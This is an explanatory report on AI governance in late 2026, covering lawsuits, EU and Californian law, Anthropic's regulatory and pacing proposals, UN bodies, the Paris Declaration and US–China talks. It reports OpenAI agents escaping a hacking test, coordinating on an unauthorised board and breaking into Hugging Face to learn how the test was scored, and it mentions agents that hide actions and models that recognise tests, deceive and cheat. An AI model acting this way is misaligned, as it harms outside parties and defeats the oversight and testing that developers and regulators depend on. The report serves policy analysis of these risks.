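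States have also gone to court. Florida sued OpenAI in June and later asked a judge to bar it from developing new models without independent safety controls. Eight more state attorneys general sued in October, mostly over harm to people who use ChatGPT. Courts can order a company to change its practices and hand over documents, but they act after the harm, and judges in different states may demand different things.

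### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack. The test was supposed to isolate them, but they got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models.

Much of what the public knows about the agents' behaviour comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. In its August report, METR found that about 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 joined the attack. The main aim of the attack seems to have been to learn how the test was scored. Nobody had told the agents to attack the company. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot".

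Within days, two members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, according to The Framework (2026), a policy newsletter. The authorities that already had some power over OpenAI took longer to respond.

| Authority | What it can do | What it had done by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Demand documents, evaluate models, restrict sales, impose fines | Reportedly questioned OpenAI and Anthropic and planned formal investigations |
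| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Act against unfair or deceptive business practices | Sent subpoenas to both companies |
| State of California | Sue, and enforce its own AI law | Sued OpenAI on 16 November |
| Super Intelligence Force | Coordinate and advise | Commissioned a report on AI risks |

California alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate protections, according to the Los Angeles Times. If the court agrees, other developers will have a strong reason to contain their tests properly, though a judgment could take years.

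Stan notes that the FTC's inquiry covers METR as well as the two companies, and that the FTC chairman who opened it also helps lead the task force that is supposed to work with them. Aviation keeps fact-finding separate from punishment, but METR has no such protection, and an evaluator under investigation may be less willing to publish its next report.

### Tests that happen before release

The European Commission's enforcement powers under the AI Act took effect a few weeks after the break-in. OpenAI's duties under the Act already applied in July, but the Commission could not yet impose a fine. By mid-October, the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic, which had disclosed similar incidents, how they contain and test their models. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

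The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the Commission has no case. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and its drafters wanted to keep officials out of the laboratory. On this reading, a company could lose control of an unreleased model during a test without coming under the Act.

The same clause does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as testing that a company does on purpose, outside a laboratory, to see how a system performs in its intended use. The Commission can argue that the test meets this definition because it involved Hugging Face's computers, but OpenAI can say that it was running a laboratory test that went wrong. The Commission's position is stronger if the model was already on sale in some form, because the exemption would then no longer apply. The Commission can also cite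 the code, in which OpenAI accepted that it must manage risks throughout a model's life, including before release, though a court may have to settle the dispute.

California's law has a similar gap. Its list of critical incidents includes loss of control over a model only if someone is killed or injured. It also includes a model deceiving its developers to get around controls, unless this happens during a test designed to provoke it. A break-in to another company's computers may not count if nobody was hurt.

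The accord fits the incident better than either law does. Its first layer covers training, and it specifically mentions hacking by models, no doubt because the incident had just happened. Legislators in 2024 and 2025 were mostly thinking about what customers would do with a finished model. This is a small example of Collingridge's problem. The accord still isn't a better protection, because OpenAI would face no penalty for breaking it.

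### Testing models as regulators test aircraft

In June 2026, before the break-in, Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposed that the United States regulate frontier models roughly as it regulates aircraft. Anthropic published a legislative proposal with the essay and promised to put substantial money behind it. The scheme has five parts:

- Outside experts would test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that speeds up the other three.
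- The government could block or reverse a release if the risks were unacceptable, but only on those four grounds.
- The testers could be a government agency, or private firms that the government licenses and inspects.
- Developers would have to protect their models against theft.
- They would have to report safety incidents promptly.

Anthropic had asked only for transparency until then. Amodei says this was because nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules would probably have created paperwork and missed the real risks. He thinks newer models' skill at finding security flaws has now made the danger clear for hacking, and that biology may be next. He also expects that the most powerful systems may one day need controls closer to those on nuclear material.

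The comparison with aircraft is imperfect because a regulator can take years to certify an airliner that will fly for decades, while AI companies release new models every few months. A check before release also would not have stopped the Hugging Face break-in, because the agents escaped during testing. The security and reporting rules in the proposal might have helped, but the proposal would also need a rule on how developers contain models that have not yet been certified.

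### Who can afford the rules

Rules like these may benefit the companies that propose them. In *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears*, Chen (2026) criticizes the accord on the grounds that the largest developers present themselves as the natural choice to write safety rules, and smaller rivals then face costs that the large ones can easily absorb. He also reports that 26 state attorneys general asked Congress to legislate on AI safety without shielding the leading companies from competition. The criticism is stronger against compulsory testing than against the accord, which is voluntary.

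The usual reply is that a compute threshold exempts small companies, but how well this answers the objection depends on where the threshold is. Suppose an outside test cost $1 million. That would add about 7% to the $14 million cost of a training run at Europe's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, but only 0.7% at the 10²⁶ threshold in California's law. A high threshold therefore answers most of the objection about money. A three-month delay would still hurt a newcomer with one model more than a company that already has several on sale.

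Anthropic later gave its critics a stronger case when it circulated a draft bill in October. The bill would let the Commerce Department ask a court to block a model only if there was a foreseeable and immediate danger that the model would kill or badly injure more than 50 people, or do $1 billion in damage. It would also override some state laws, including SB 53. Lau and colleagues report that safety advocates found the draft weaker than a bipartisan bill already before the House, and that Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI said it could make dangerous models harder to block than they are under existing law. Anthropic replied that it would change the wording on state laws and reconsider the thresholds.

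The episode supports a narrower version of the regulatory capture charge. It shows how much a rule can weaken when the company it would bind writes the draft, but shows less about the effect on small rivals. The Hugging Face break-in would probably have fallen far short of that threshold.

Letting large companies set standards by agreement also creates a competition problem. In September, four customers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI's parent, arguing that their talk of slowing development together broke antitrust law. Companies are much less exposed to that accusation when they follow a public rule than when they meet to agree on one.

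### The case against binding rules

Amodei's account of 2023 is a good argument against legislating early, and a sceptic can say that it still holds. Companies know their models better than any regulator, and even they struggle to test models that can recognise when they are being tested. A government licence based on unreliable tests would reassure people without protecting them. American officials made a similar objection to biological weapons inspections in 2001.

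Numbers written into law also go out of date. When drafters chose Europe's threshold in 2023, it was close to the computing power used to train the most advanced models. Developers have since learned to build more capable models with less computing power, for instance by distilling other companies' models. The Commission can amend the threshold without a new law, which makes the problem manageable, but only if its small staff notice these changes in time.

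A power to block models also lets a government punish companies it dislikes, which is already a practical concern in Washington. In August, Sen. Mark Warner and four other senators complained that the administration's supposedly voluntary reviews of new models were unpredictable and their standards opaque, according to his office's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). Anthropic has warned investors to expect disproportionate scrutiny. Amodei's proposal includes protections against political favouritism, but a hostile administration would be the one applying them. However, the government showed in June that it could already pull a model without a published standard. A statute that listed the permitted grounds for blocking a model and allowed appeals would leave officials less discretion than they have now.

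The objection that most persuades the administration concerns China. Its proponents argue that if American companies must wait for permission while Chinese companies do not, the United States will lose its lead and other countries will use Chinese models that the US government cannot inspect.

Chinese companies need permission for some things. Since 2023 they have had to submit public chatbots for a government security assessment, largely to check their political content. Buza and Yönt Gökcen also record a third version of China's AI safety framework in September 2026. These rules differ from what Amodei proposes, and nobody outside China can easily tell how strictly officials apply the parts about dangerous capabilities. But the Chinese government evidently believes it can regulate AI to some extent without losing the race. Chinese developers who sell in Europe also fall under the AI Act.

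How far a rule sets a country back in competition depends mostly on how long compliance takes. A test that takes two or three weeks, much of it while the developer is still preparing the release, would use up little of an American lead of some months. Certification that took as long as an airliner's would last several times longer than the lead. An American law could limit the delay by giving the testers a firm deadline and enough staff to meet it, but it could not make Chinese developers run the same tests.

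## Agreements on AI between states

Making American and Chinese developers run the same tests would require an agreement between their governments, and the two governments had not made one by December 2026. No treaty covers the dangers of frontier AI. The main treaty on AI, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in September 2024, deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It lets each country that joins decide how far to apply it to private companies.

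What governments have built instead is a collection of forums, joint statements and promised phone lines, most of them less than two years old.

| Arrangement | Date | Who takes part | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network of national AI institutes | November 2024 | Ten founding members | Compare ways of testing models |
| UN scientific panel | August 2025 | 40 experts | Review the evidence |
| Global Dialogue | First met July 2026 | All UN members | Discuss AI once a year |
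| Call for Control | September 2026 | 22 leaders at its publication | Ask states to consider a new institution |
| US–China incident channel | September 2026 | Two governments | Warn each other of serious incidents |
| Paris Declaration | November 2026 | Nine governments, nine companies | Promise testing, shutdown methods and reporting |

None of these arrangements can force a developer to do anything.

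### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. In February 2026 it appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The members come from every region and sit as individuals, not as government delegates. The panel's co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the International AI Safety Report, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist. The panel publishes a report every year and shorter briefs on urgent issues. It may not cover military AI or tell governments what to do.

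The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first report, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July 2026. The panel warned that protections are not keeping pace with what AI can do, and that conclusive evidence may arrive too late for governments to act on it. The report covers seven fields, from economics to child safety, though the panel's 40 members first met only in March.

The panel's September brief was narrower and more useful. It dealt with one event, the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and came out about two months later. The panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), names three conditions that coincided in July: the agents had a goal their makers did not intend, they were able to pursue it, and their environment allowed it. It gives two explanations. The simpler is that people neglected basic cybersecurity.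 The more worrying is that current training methods can produce agents that adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing.

The two explanations call for different remedies. If carelessness was the whole cause, companies can fix the problem with isolation methods that security engineers already use. But if training produces agents that conceal their actions, better isolation only delays the problem, and nobody yet has a reliable solution. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, and its evidence would not have supported a forecast.

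The panel can work this fast because governments don't approve its findings. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI, says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the bloc wanted governments to give the panel some guidance and have more say in nominating experts. He says richer countries firmly opposed any channel for government influence and mostly prevailed. By contrast, governments review the drafts of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and approve its summaries, and each round of its reports takes six or seven years.

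Government approval is slow and lets governments soften the wording, but a government that has approved a text can't easily disown it later. No government has approved anything the AI panel has written, so the United States, which voted against the panel's membership, can ignore it. Oweke also notes that the briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports.

Keeping the panel independent of companies may be harder. Four of its 40 members work mainly for large American technology firms. Governments were also wary of UN agencies, which compete for mandates and shrinking donations, and didn't want the UN's digital technology office to run the secretariat alone. That office now coordinates the secretariat, with staff from two other agencies. The General Assembly asked the UN to support the panel out of existing resources, so the panel has little money of its own. It also has no power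 to demand companies' records, and must rely on what developers and outside evaluators choose to disclose.

### A forum for every country

The panel's first report was meant to inform the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Every UN member can take part on formally equal terms. If all 193 spoke for five minutes each, the speeches would take about 16 hours and fill both days.

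The session's two co-chairs, diplomats from El Salvador and Estonia, published a non-binding 18-page summary of it in September. Child protection stood out among the recurring themes, according to *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) by the Center on International Cooperation, a research institute at New York University. The subject is important but also comparatively safe, since no government wants to be seen opposing it. The Center argues that including everyone gives the Dialogue its legitimacy but also makes it hard to get beyond the lowest common denominator.

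The next session is in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs are supposed to work towards "common understandings" on a few priorities, which would go further than a summary of the discussion.

### The network of national institutes

Governments have cooperated more practically on testing. Britain and the United States announced government institutes to test advanced models in November 2023, and other countries followed. A year later, nine countries and the European Union formed a network of such bodies, which did not include China. The nine countries were Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States.

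The network began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. By then, the British institute had replaced "safety" in its name with "security", and the American one had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The network's new name made it easier for the Trump administration to stay in. It also describes the network's work more accurately, since its members measure models and have no power to make them safe.

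The members have run several joint tests. In the first, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 on general knowledge, made-up answers and performance in several languages. In the third, in 2025, members tested whether agents would leak private information, help with fraud or carry out cyberattacks. They mainly wanted to study the methods, including how far they could trust one AI model to grade another. This work is slow but necessary. Aviation regulators accept each other's certificates only because they have agreed on what a certificate means, and a similar system for AI could not work until two institutes testing the same model get the same result.

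The network has no inspectors. Each government funds its own institute, and budgets vary greatly. Britain's institute has received around £66 million a year, while Congress set aside up to $10 million for the American one in 2024. Institutes usually see unreleased models only with the developer's consent.

### The Call for Control

On 21 September 2026, the day of the panel's brief, a group of leaders asked for something stronger. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) listed 22 signatories that day and remained open to others. Twenty-one of them represented 20 countries, since Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. The list included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, but not those of the United States, China, Britain, France,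 Japan or India.

The signatories made three requests:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and help countries in all regions get expertise and trusted evaluations.
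3. UN members should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed".

It is odd to address the first request to companies, because they can promise to test their models but only a government can make testing mandatory. Several signatories could introduce a law requiring tests in their own countries, and those in the European Union already have one.

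The third request is the most ambitious, but it is worded cautiously. States would only "explore" the institution. It would "enable" verification, which might mean sending inspectors or publishing a manual for national ones. The institution would call a meeting when a model crossed a threshold, but the text doesn't specify what the participants could decide.

A capability threshold is also harder to apply than the European Union's threshold for computing power. A developer can calculate in advance how many operations a training run will take, but has to test a model to learn whether it can plan a cyberattack without help, for example, and models increasingly recognise tests. Somebody would have to choose the test, run it on a model that might still be secret, and report a result that the developer had good commercial reasons to dispute. The signatories left all of this open, probably because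 settling it would have reduced the number of signatories.

### The Paris Declaration

Seven weeks later, on 9 November 2026, companies signed an international text alongside governments. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) names the signatories:

- **Governments:** Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone.
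- **Companies:** Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

OpenAI thus signed next to the company its agents had broken into.

The wording moves between firm promises and much softer statements.

| Who | What they commit to | What they only recognise or explore |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | Offer whistleblowers secure channels without fear of retaliation | The need for laws on who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders |
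| Developers | Disclose what models can do, their limits and known risks; be able to shut down models within their control, including in training and internal use | The danger of people stripping protections out of models that anyone can download |
| Both | Build a common framework for evaluation; publish non-sensitive results in a standard format; comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise | Whether a new mechanism for reporting incidents would help |

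The developers' promise about shutdown is the most valuable of these. It applies before release, the stage when the July break-in happened and where European and Californian law is weakest. The words "within their control" limit the promise, since a company can't switch off a copy that somebody else has downloaded. Developers also promised to support independent evaluation, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and consistent with existing arrangements, so a company that already lets in evaluators on its own terms could carry on as before.

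The declaration is not legally binding. It sets no deadlines or penalties and creates no secretariat to check whether signatories keep their promises. The commitment to follow national standards adds little, because companies already have to obey the law. The signatures may still have some legal effect in the United States, where the Federal Trade Commission can treat a company's broken public promise as a deceptive practice.

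Who did not sign the declaration matters more than its wording. The United States, China, Germany, India and the European Commission did not sign, and neither did Google, Meta, xAI, Amazon or any Chinese developer. Google, Meta and xAI had all signed the White House accord six weeks earlier, so they were not refusing all voluntary promises. Several of the companies that did sign are far from the frontier, such as Synthesia, which makes videos with artificial presenters, and Black Forest Labs, which is known for image generators. Still, the declaration covers Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the three companies with the strongest public models.

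Only five countries were on both the Paris list and the September list: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway. Of the 24 countries that backed at least one of the two texts, only Britain and France are permanent members of the UN Security Council.

### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China, the two governments that did not join either text, are home to the companies that build nearly all frontier models. They have preferred to talk to each other. Their officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November President Biden and President Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

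Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026. Their officials discussed it in September during trade talks, in exchanges that China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) calls "candid, in-depth and constructive", and a summit in Washington followed. On 26 September both governments said they would set up a channel for AI-related incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The leaders also agreed to call AI "super intelligence", as Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. They signed no formal agreement on AI.

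Before the next summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would share testing methods and create a direct line for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Two days before the leaders met, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that neither government had explained who would staff the line or what would happen after an alert.

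Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, but it is less clear whether the promised dialogue between officials took place. Neither the Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) nor the Chinese account in Xiong (2026), *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, mentions a separate session or describes a working channel.

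The only result Bessent announced concerned weapons. He said the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same sentence, he said AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", which is a much narrower rule. A drone that picks its own target in a small skirmish would break the first rule but perhaps not the second. The Chinese account includes Xi's call for AI to stay under human control but no military pledge. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the pledge will work. Checking compliance would be very difficult because the same drone can fly with or without a human's approval, depending on its software.

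The meeting took place three days after Washington tightened its chip controls. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, quotes a consultant who thinks that farm trade is much easier to advance than AI or chips and that both sides may want to start with something easy. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December.

An incident line could still be worth having. If AI agents escaped from a test in China and broke into an American company, much as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, American officials might mistake it for an attack ordered by the Chinese government. A quick call explaining that it was an accident could prevent a dangerous mistake, but only if the Americans believed it, and a government that had ordered an attack would say the same thing. The caller would therefore need evidence, such as records of what the agents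 did, which is one reason to share testing methods first.

The hotline would also work only if officials on both sides were willing to answer it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the American defence secretary asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart, who declined.

### Secret weaknesses in codes

Two weeks after Shenzhen, companies and governments had to coordinate on a real problem, and did so without publicly using any of these arrangements. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both had told the US government first.

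Their joint statement did not name the algorithms or disclose the methods. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both moved up their own switch to those standards, to the first half of 2027. Three days earlier, the National Security Agency (NSA) had urged that the most sensitive American networks make the same switch faster. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the Americans had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms now in use, The Record reported.

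On the public evidence, this was a fairly good outcome. Two fierce competitors kept a dangerous secret, warned a government and published one consistent statement, and a second government vouched for the finding. But they had no agreed procedure to follow. Researchers who find a flaw in a program usually tell its manufacturer privately and wait some months for a repair before publishing. An algorithm has no manufacturer to tell. Banks, phone makers and governments around the world build it into their own systems, and nobody can warn them all without also warning the people who would exploit the flaw.

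Somebody has to decide who hears about a weakness first. In this case two companies decided, and then the US government did, and it chose to brief Britain. The NSA protects American networks but also breaks foreign codes, so it could gain if other countries learned of a weakness late. There is no evidence that it acted on that interest here, but other governments have to trust that it didn't.

The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies announced no pause, though they restricted access to the findings. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If she is right, a Chinese laboratory may find the same weaknesses.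 The incident line Bessent described is for accidents involving a country's models, so it may not cover such a discovery.

### One central body or many

A permanent organisation with a duty to receive such warnings and pass them on fairly would at least remove the need to improvise. In 2023, three of OpenAI's founders proposed an organisation like the International Atomic Energy Agency for superintelligence, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres supported the idea.

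Less than a year later, the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) judged that the search for a single institution to govern AI had faded. Its researchers expected a regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions that govern one subject with no single body in charge. Climate policy works this way. The IPCC reviews the science, several treaties set obligations, separate funds pay poorer countries, and large economies also negotiate in smaller groups.

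The Carnegie researchers thought this suits AI for three reasons. Studying the technology, widening access to it and limiting its military use are different jobs, and different institutions can do them at the same time. Each institution can choose its members, so all countries can join the scientific work while a few that trust each other handle sensitive matters. And governments can begin without a treaty, which could take many years to negotiate.

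They also admitted that with nobody in charge, some jobs get done twice and others not at all, and that a government that dislikes one forum can turn to another or start its own. There are already signs of this. In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with its headquarters in Shanghai. The companies that signed in Washington but not in Paris made a similar choice between forums, whatever their reasons.

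Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp had weighed the same question in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020). They thought a central body would carry more political weight, avoid duplicated costs, and help poorer countries, which can't afford to send experts to a dozen forums. But they also thought it would be slow to set up and change, and that states might be stuck with a bad design, which might be worse than fragmentation.

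Each side is right about a different task. Several groups can review the science, and competition between them may even improve it, but verification is harder to divide. A developer that had to admit five separate inspectorates would lose a great deal of time and expose its secrets to all five, and a capability threshold is of little use if each group measures it differently. Aviation compromises by having one organisation set the standards while national regulators inspect. The Call for Control could accommodate a similar arrangement, since its signatories want to build on what exists as well as explore something new.

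The main obstacle for both camps is US opposition. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A regime complex can do some useful things without US participation, but a central inspectorate would have very little to inspect if it could not enter American laboratories.

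### Barbados and the demand for access

On 23 November 2026, at the close of a Special Summit on AI Safety in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged UN members to develop a framework for managing AI's risks within a year and to put independent oversight in place, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). His term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to press members to act.

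Governments might well agree on a statement of principles by November 2027, but an oversight body with real powers is very unlikely by then. The UN has not moved that fast before. World leaders agreed in September 2024 to set up the scientific panel on AI. The General Assembly took eleven months to settle the terms, and the panel, which can only publish, first met more than 17 months after the leaders' decision.

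Many of the countries at the summit were concerned with access to AI as well as oversight. Xinhua reports that the host, Prime Minister Mia Mottley, wanted all countries to be able to develop and test AI themselves and to decide how they use it. Participants proposed that governments, businesses and charities pay for regional pools of AI chips, which would give each country a basic level of computing power. The summit's closing text, the Bridgetown Call to Action, asked for more investment in AI in the developing world.

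A modest pool would be affordable. At $2 per chip per hour, renting 1,000 advanced chips for a year costs about $17.5 million:

1,000 × 8,760 hours × $2 ≈ $17.5 million

Universities and hospitals in a region could use those chips to run and adapt existing models. In a year, the pool would provide roughly enough computing power for one training run at the European Union's threshold, which is far behind the frontier. The users would still depend on American export policy, because most of the chips would probably be Nvidia's.

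Small states want a say in AI agreements because of the risks as well as the benefits. An AI agent that escapes from a laboratory in California can attack a server in Barbados, which has no say in how the laboratory contains its agents. But small states have little to bargain with. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries got help with nuclear power in exchange for giving up nuclear weapons. Most developing countries can't offer a similar trade on AI because they have no frontier developer to restrain. They can offer votes, customers and, in countries like Malaysia and Brazil, sites for data centres.

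So far this has gotten them mentioned in the agreements. The leaders who signed the Call for Control wanted stronger oversight without widening the gap in access, and the Paris signatories want evaluation methods to reach countries in more regions. Neither group committed money to these goals.

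## Proposals for an international AI agency, a controlled pace or a ban

The leaders who signed the Call for Control asked states to explore a new institution but didn't design one. Others have published designs but disagree about how much AI development the world should allow. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, would let it continue under inspection. More than a thousand employees of AI companies want governments to be able to slow it. A third group would stop development well short of superintelligence.

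### An agency on the nuclear model

Belfield proposes four institutions:

1. **National rules.** Companies would notify their government before any training run above a set amount of compute, at first 10²⁶ operations. Later, regulators could also demand a written case that the run is safe, audit the data centre and decide whether the company may release the model.
2. **An International AI Agency.** It would write common standards, monitor whether members meet them, and help spread the benefits of AI.
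3. **A Secure Chips Agreement.** Members would stop exporting large quantities of the best AI chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant.
4. **An allied project.** The United States, its allies and private companies would move the largest training runs to jointly run sites with heavy security, starting with a pilot.

The second and third institutions copy the nuclear bargain, but reward countries for accepting inspection with chips instead of reactors. One advantage of chips is that they go out of date within a few years, so a country that stockpiled them and then left the agreement would fall behind. The controls would also leave most of the electronics trade unaffected, because they would cover fewer than one in 400,000 chips.

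Belfield's agency would examine companies and data centres directly. Robert Trager and colleagues propose a rival design, modelled on aviation, in which an international body certifies each country's regulator. That would be easier for governments to accept, but everyone would depend on the American regulator, as they did with the Boeing 737 MAX.

Critics of an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) have said that governments don't agree on the danger, that software is intangible, and that the IAEA failed. Belfield replies that testing will supply evidence about the danger, that training a frontier model takes enormous physical facilities, and that most assessments of the IAEA are favourable. The reply about facilities is the strongest. The reply about testing is weaker than it was in 2024, because models have since become better at recognising when they are being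 tested.

A more serious problem is that the reward, access to chips, works least well on the United States, the country whose participation matters most. It already controls the supply of the best chips, so the offer gives it no reason to let inspectors into its laboratories. Its government also opposes global regulation of AI. American officials would need some other reason to want the agency, such as fear of an accident or a wish to see inside Chinese data centres.

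But Belfield thinks an agency without China is more likely, because of general hostility, Chinese anger at the chip controls and Western fears of espionage. In 2024 he judged chip smuggling to be fairly insignificant, but Epoch AI later estimated that smuggled chips supplied about a third of China's AI computing power. This suggests that many chips would evade the limits in a chips agreement unless somebody tracked them after sale.

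Belfield accepts that building all this could take years or decades. The IAEA opened in 1957 but did not have its standard agreement for full inspections until the early 1970s.

### Asking for a brake

Staff at the leading AI companies fear they have much less time. On 28 July 2026, soon after the break-in at Hugging Face, they published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that eventually gathered 1,386 signatures. *Pacing the Frontier* says the companies believe they may be close to automating AI research. If models can design better models, a process known as recursive self-improvement, progress could become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results.

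The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they wanted only the option of a pause. Mowshowitz writes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the statement as companies.

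Some people who run AI companies have asked for help in slowing down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes their problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by competing whatever the others do, although all would be better off if everyone held back. The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026) reports that Anthropic had already said in June that the world should have the option of a slowdown, while cautioning against acting alone.

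A reader on the forum LessWrong illustrated this reasoning with rough numbers. If Anthropic's leaders believe that AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if their company develops advanced AI first, and a 60% chance if a rival does, then stopping alone would make the world less safe by their own estimate. But every company can reason the same way and consider itself the careful one. If an outside body could hold them all to the same pace, no one would need to decide which company is right.

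### What the time would be for

Amodei set out a plan in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he proposed three steps:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access to its work, much as an employee would have.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government support where competition law gets in the way.
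- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

He had opposed a slowdown in 2023 because researchers could have done little with the extra time. He wrote that studying the weak models of that period to learn about dangerous ones was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models deceive and cheat, so researchers can study them to learn how to prevent it. He thought an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

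The first step would let outsiders verify the other two, and Anthropic committed to it without waiting for its rivals. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervision works only because the government can impose serious penalties. He also notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing, which went ahead in November.

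### A six-week delay

On 30 November Amodei partly answered the point about penalties in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which went further than the testing law he had proposed in June. Under his new proposal, companies would have to let in outside evaluators, and the government could block a model's training as well as its release. A company would also have to wait, initially for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable new model to help build the next one.

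Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it does what its developers intend) and to protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and the company would extend it if necessary. Anthropic will also try a 14-day version of the waiting period.

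Anthropic and OpenAI had each already suspended some training during the summer after their agents misbehaved, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. This time the company paused before anything had gone wrong.

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives the median estimate of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. The group thinks its model slightly understates the effect. The estimate is low because only pretraining stops. Researchers keep running smaller experiments and finding better methods, which they can use when the large run starts.

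The waiting periods would do more, because they would slow every later generation of models. The group's median estimates are:

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

These figures come from a model of a process nobody has yet observed, and their ranges are wide. The estimate for the longer wait also makes the generous assumptions that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. The group wants a much bigger slowdown than Amodei does, so it has no reason to overstate what his plan would achieve. Even so, its best-case estimate is well short of the year or two that Amodei hoped for.

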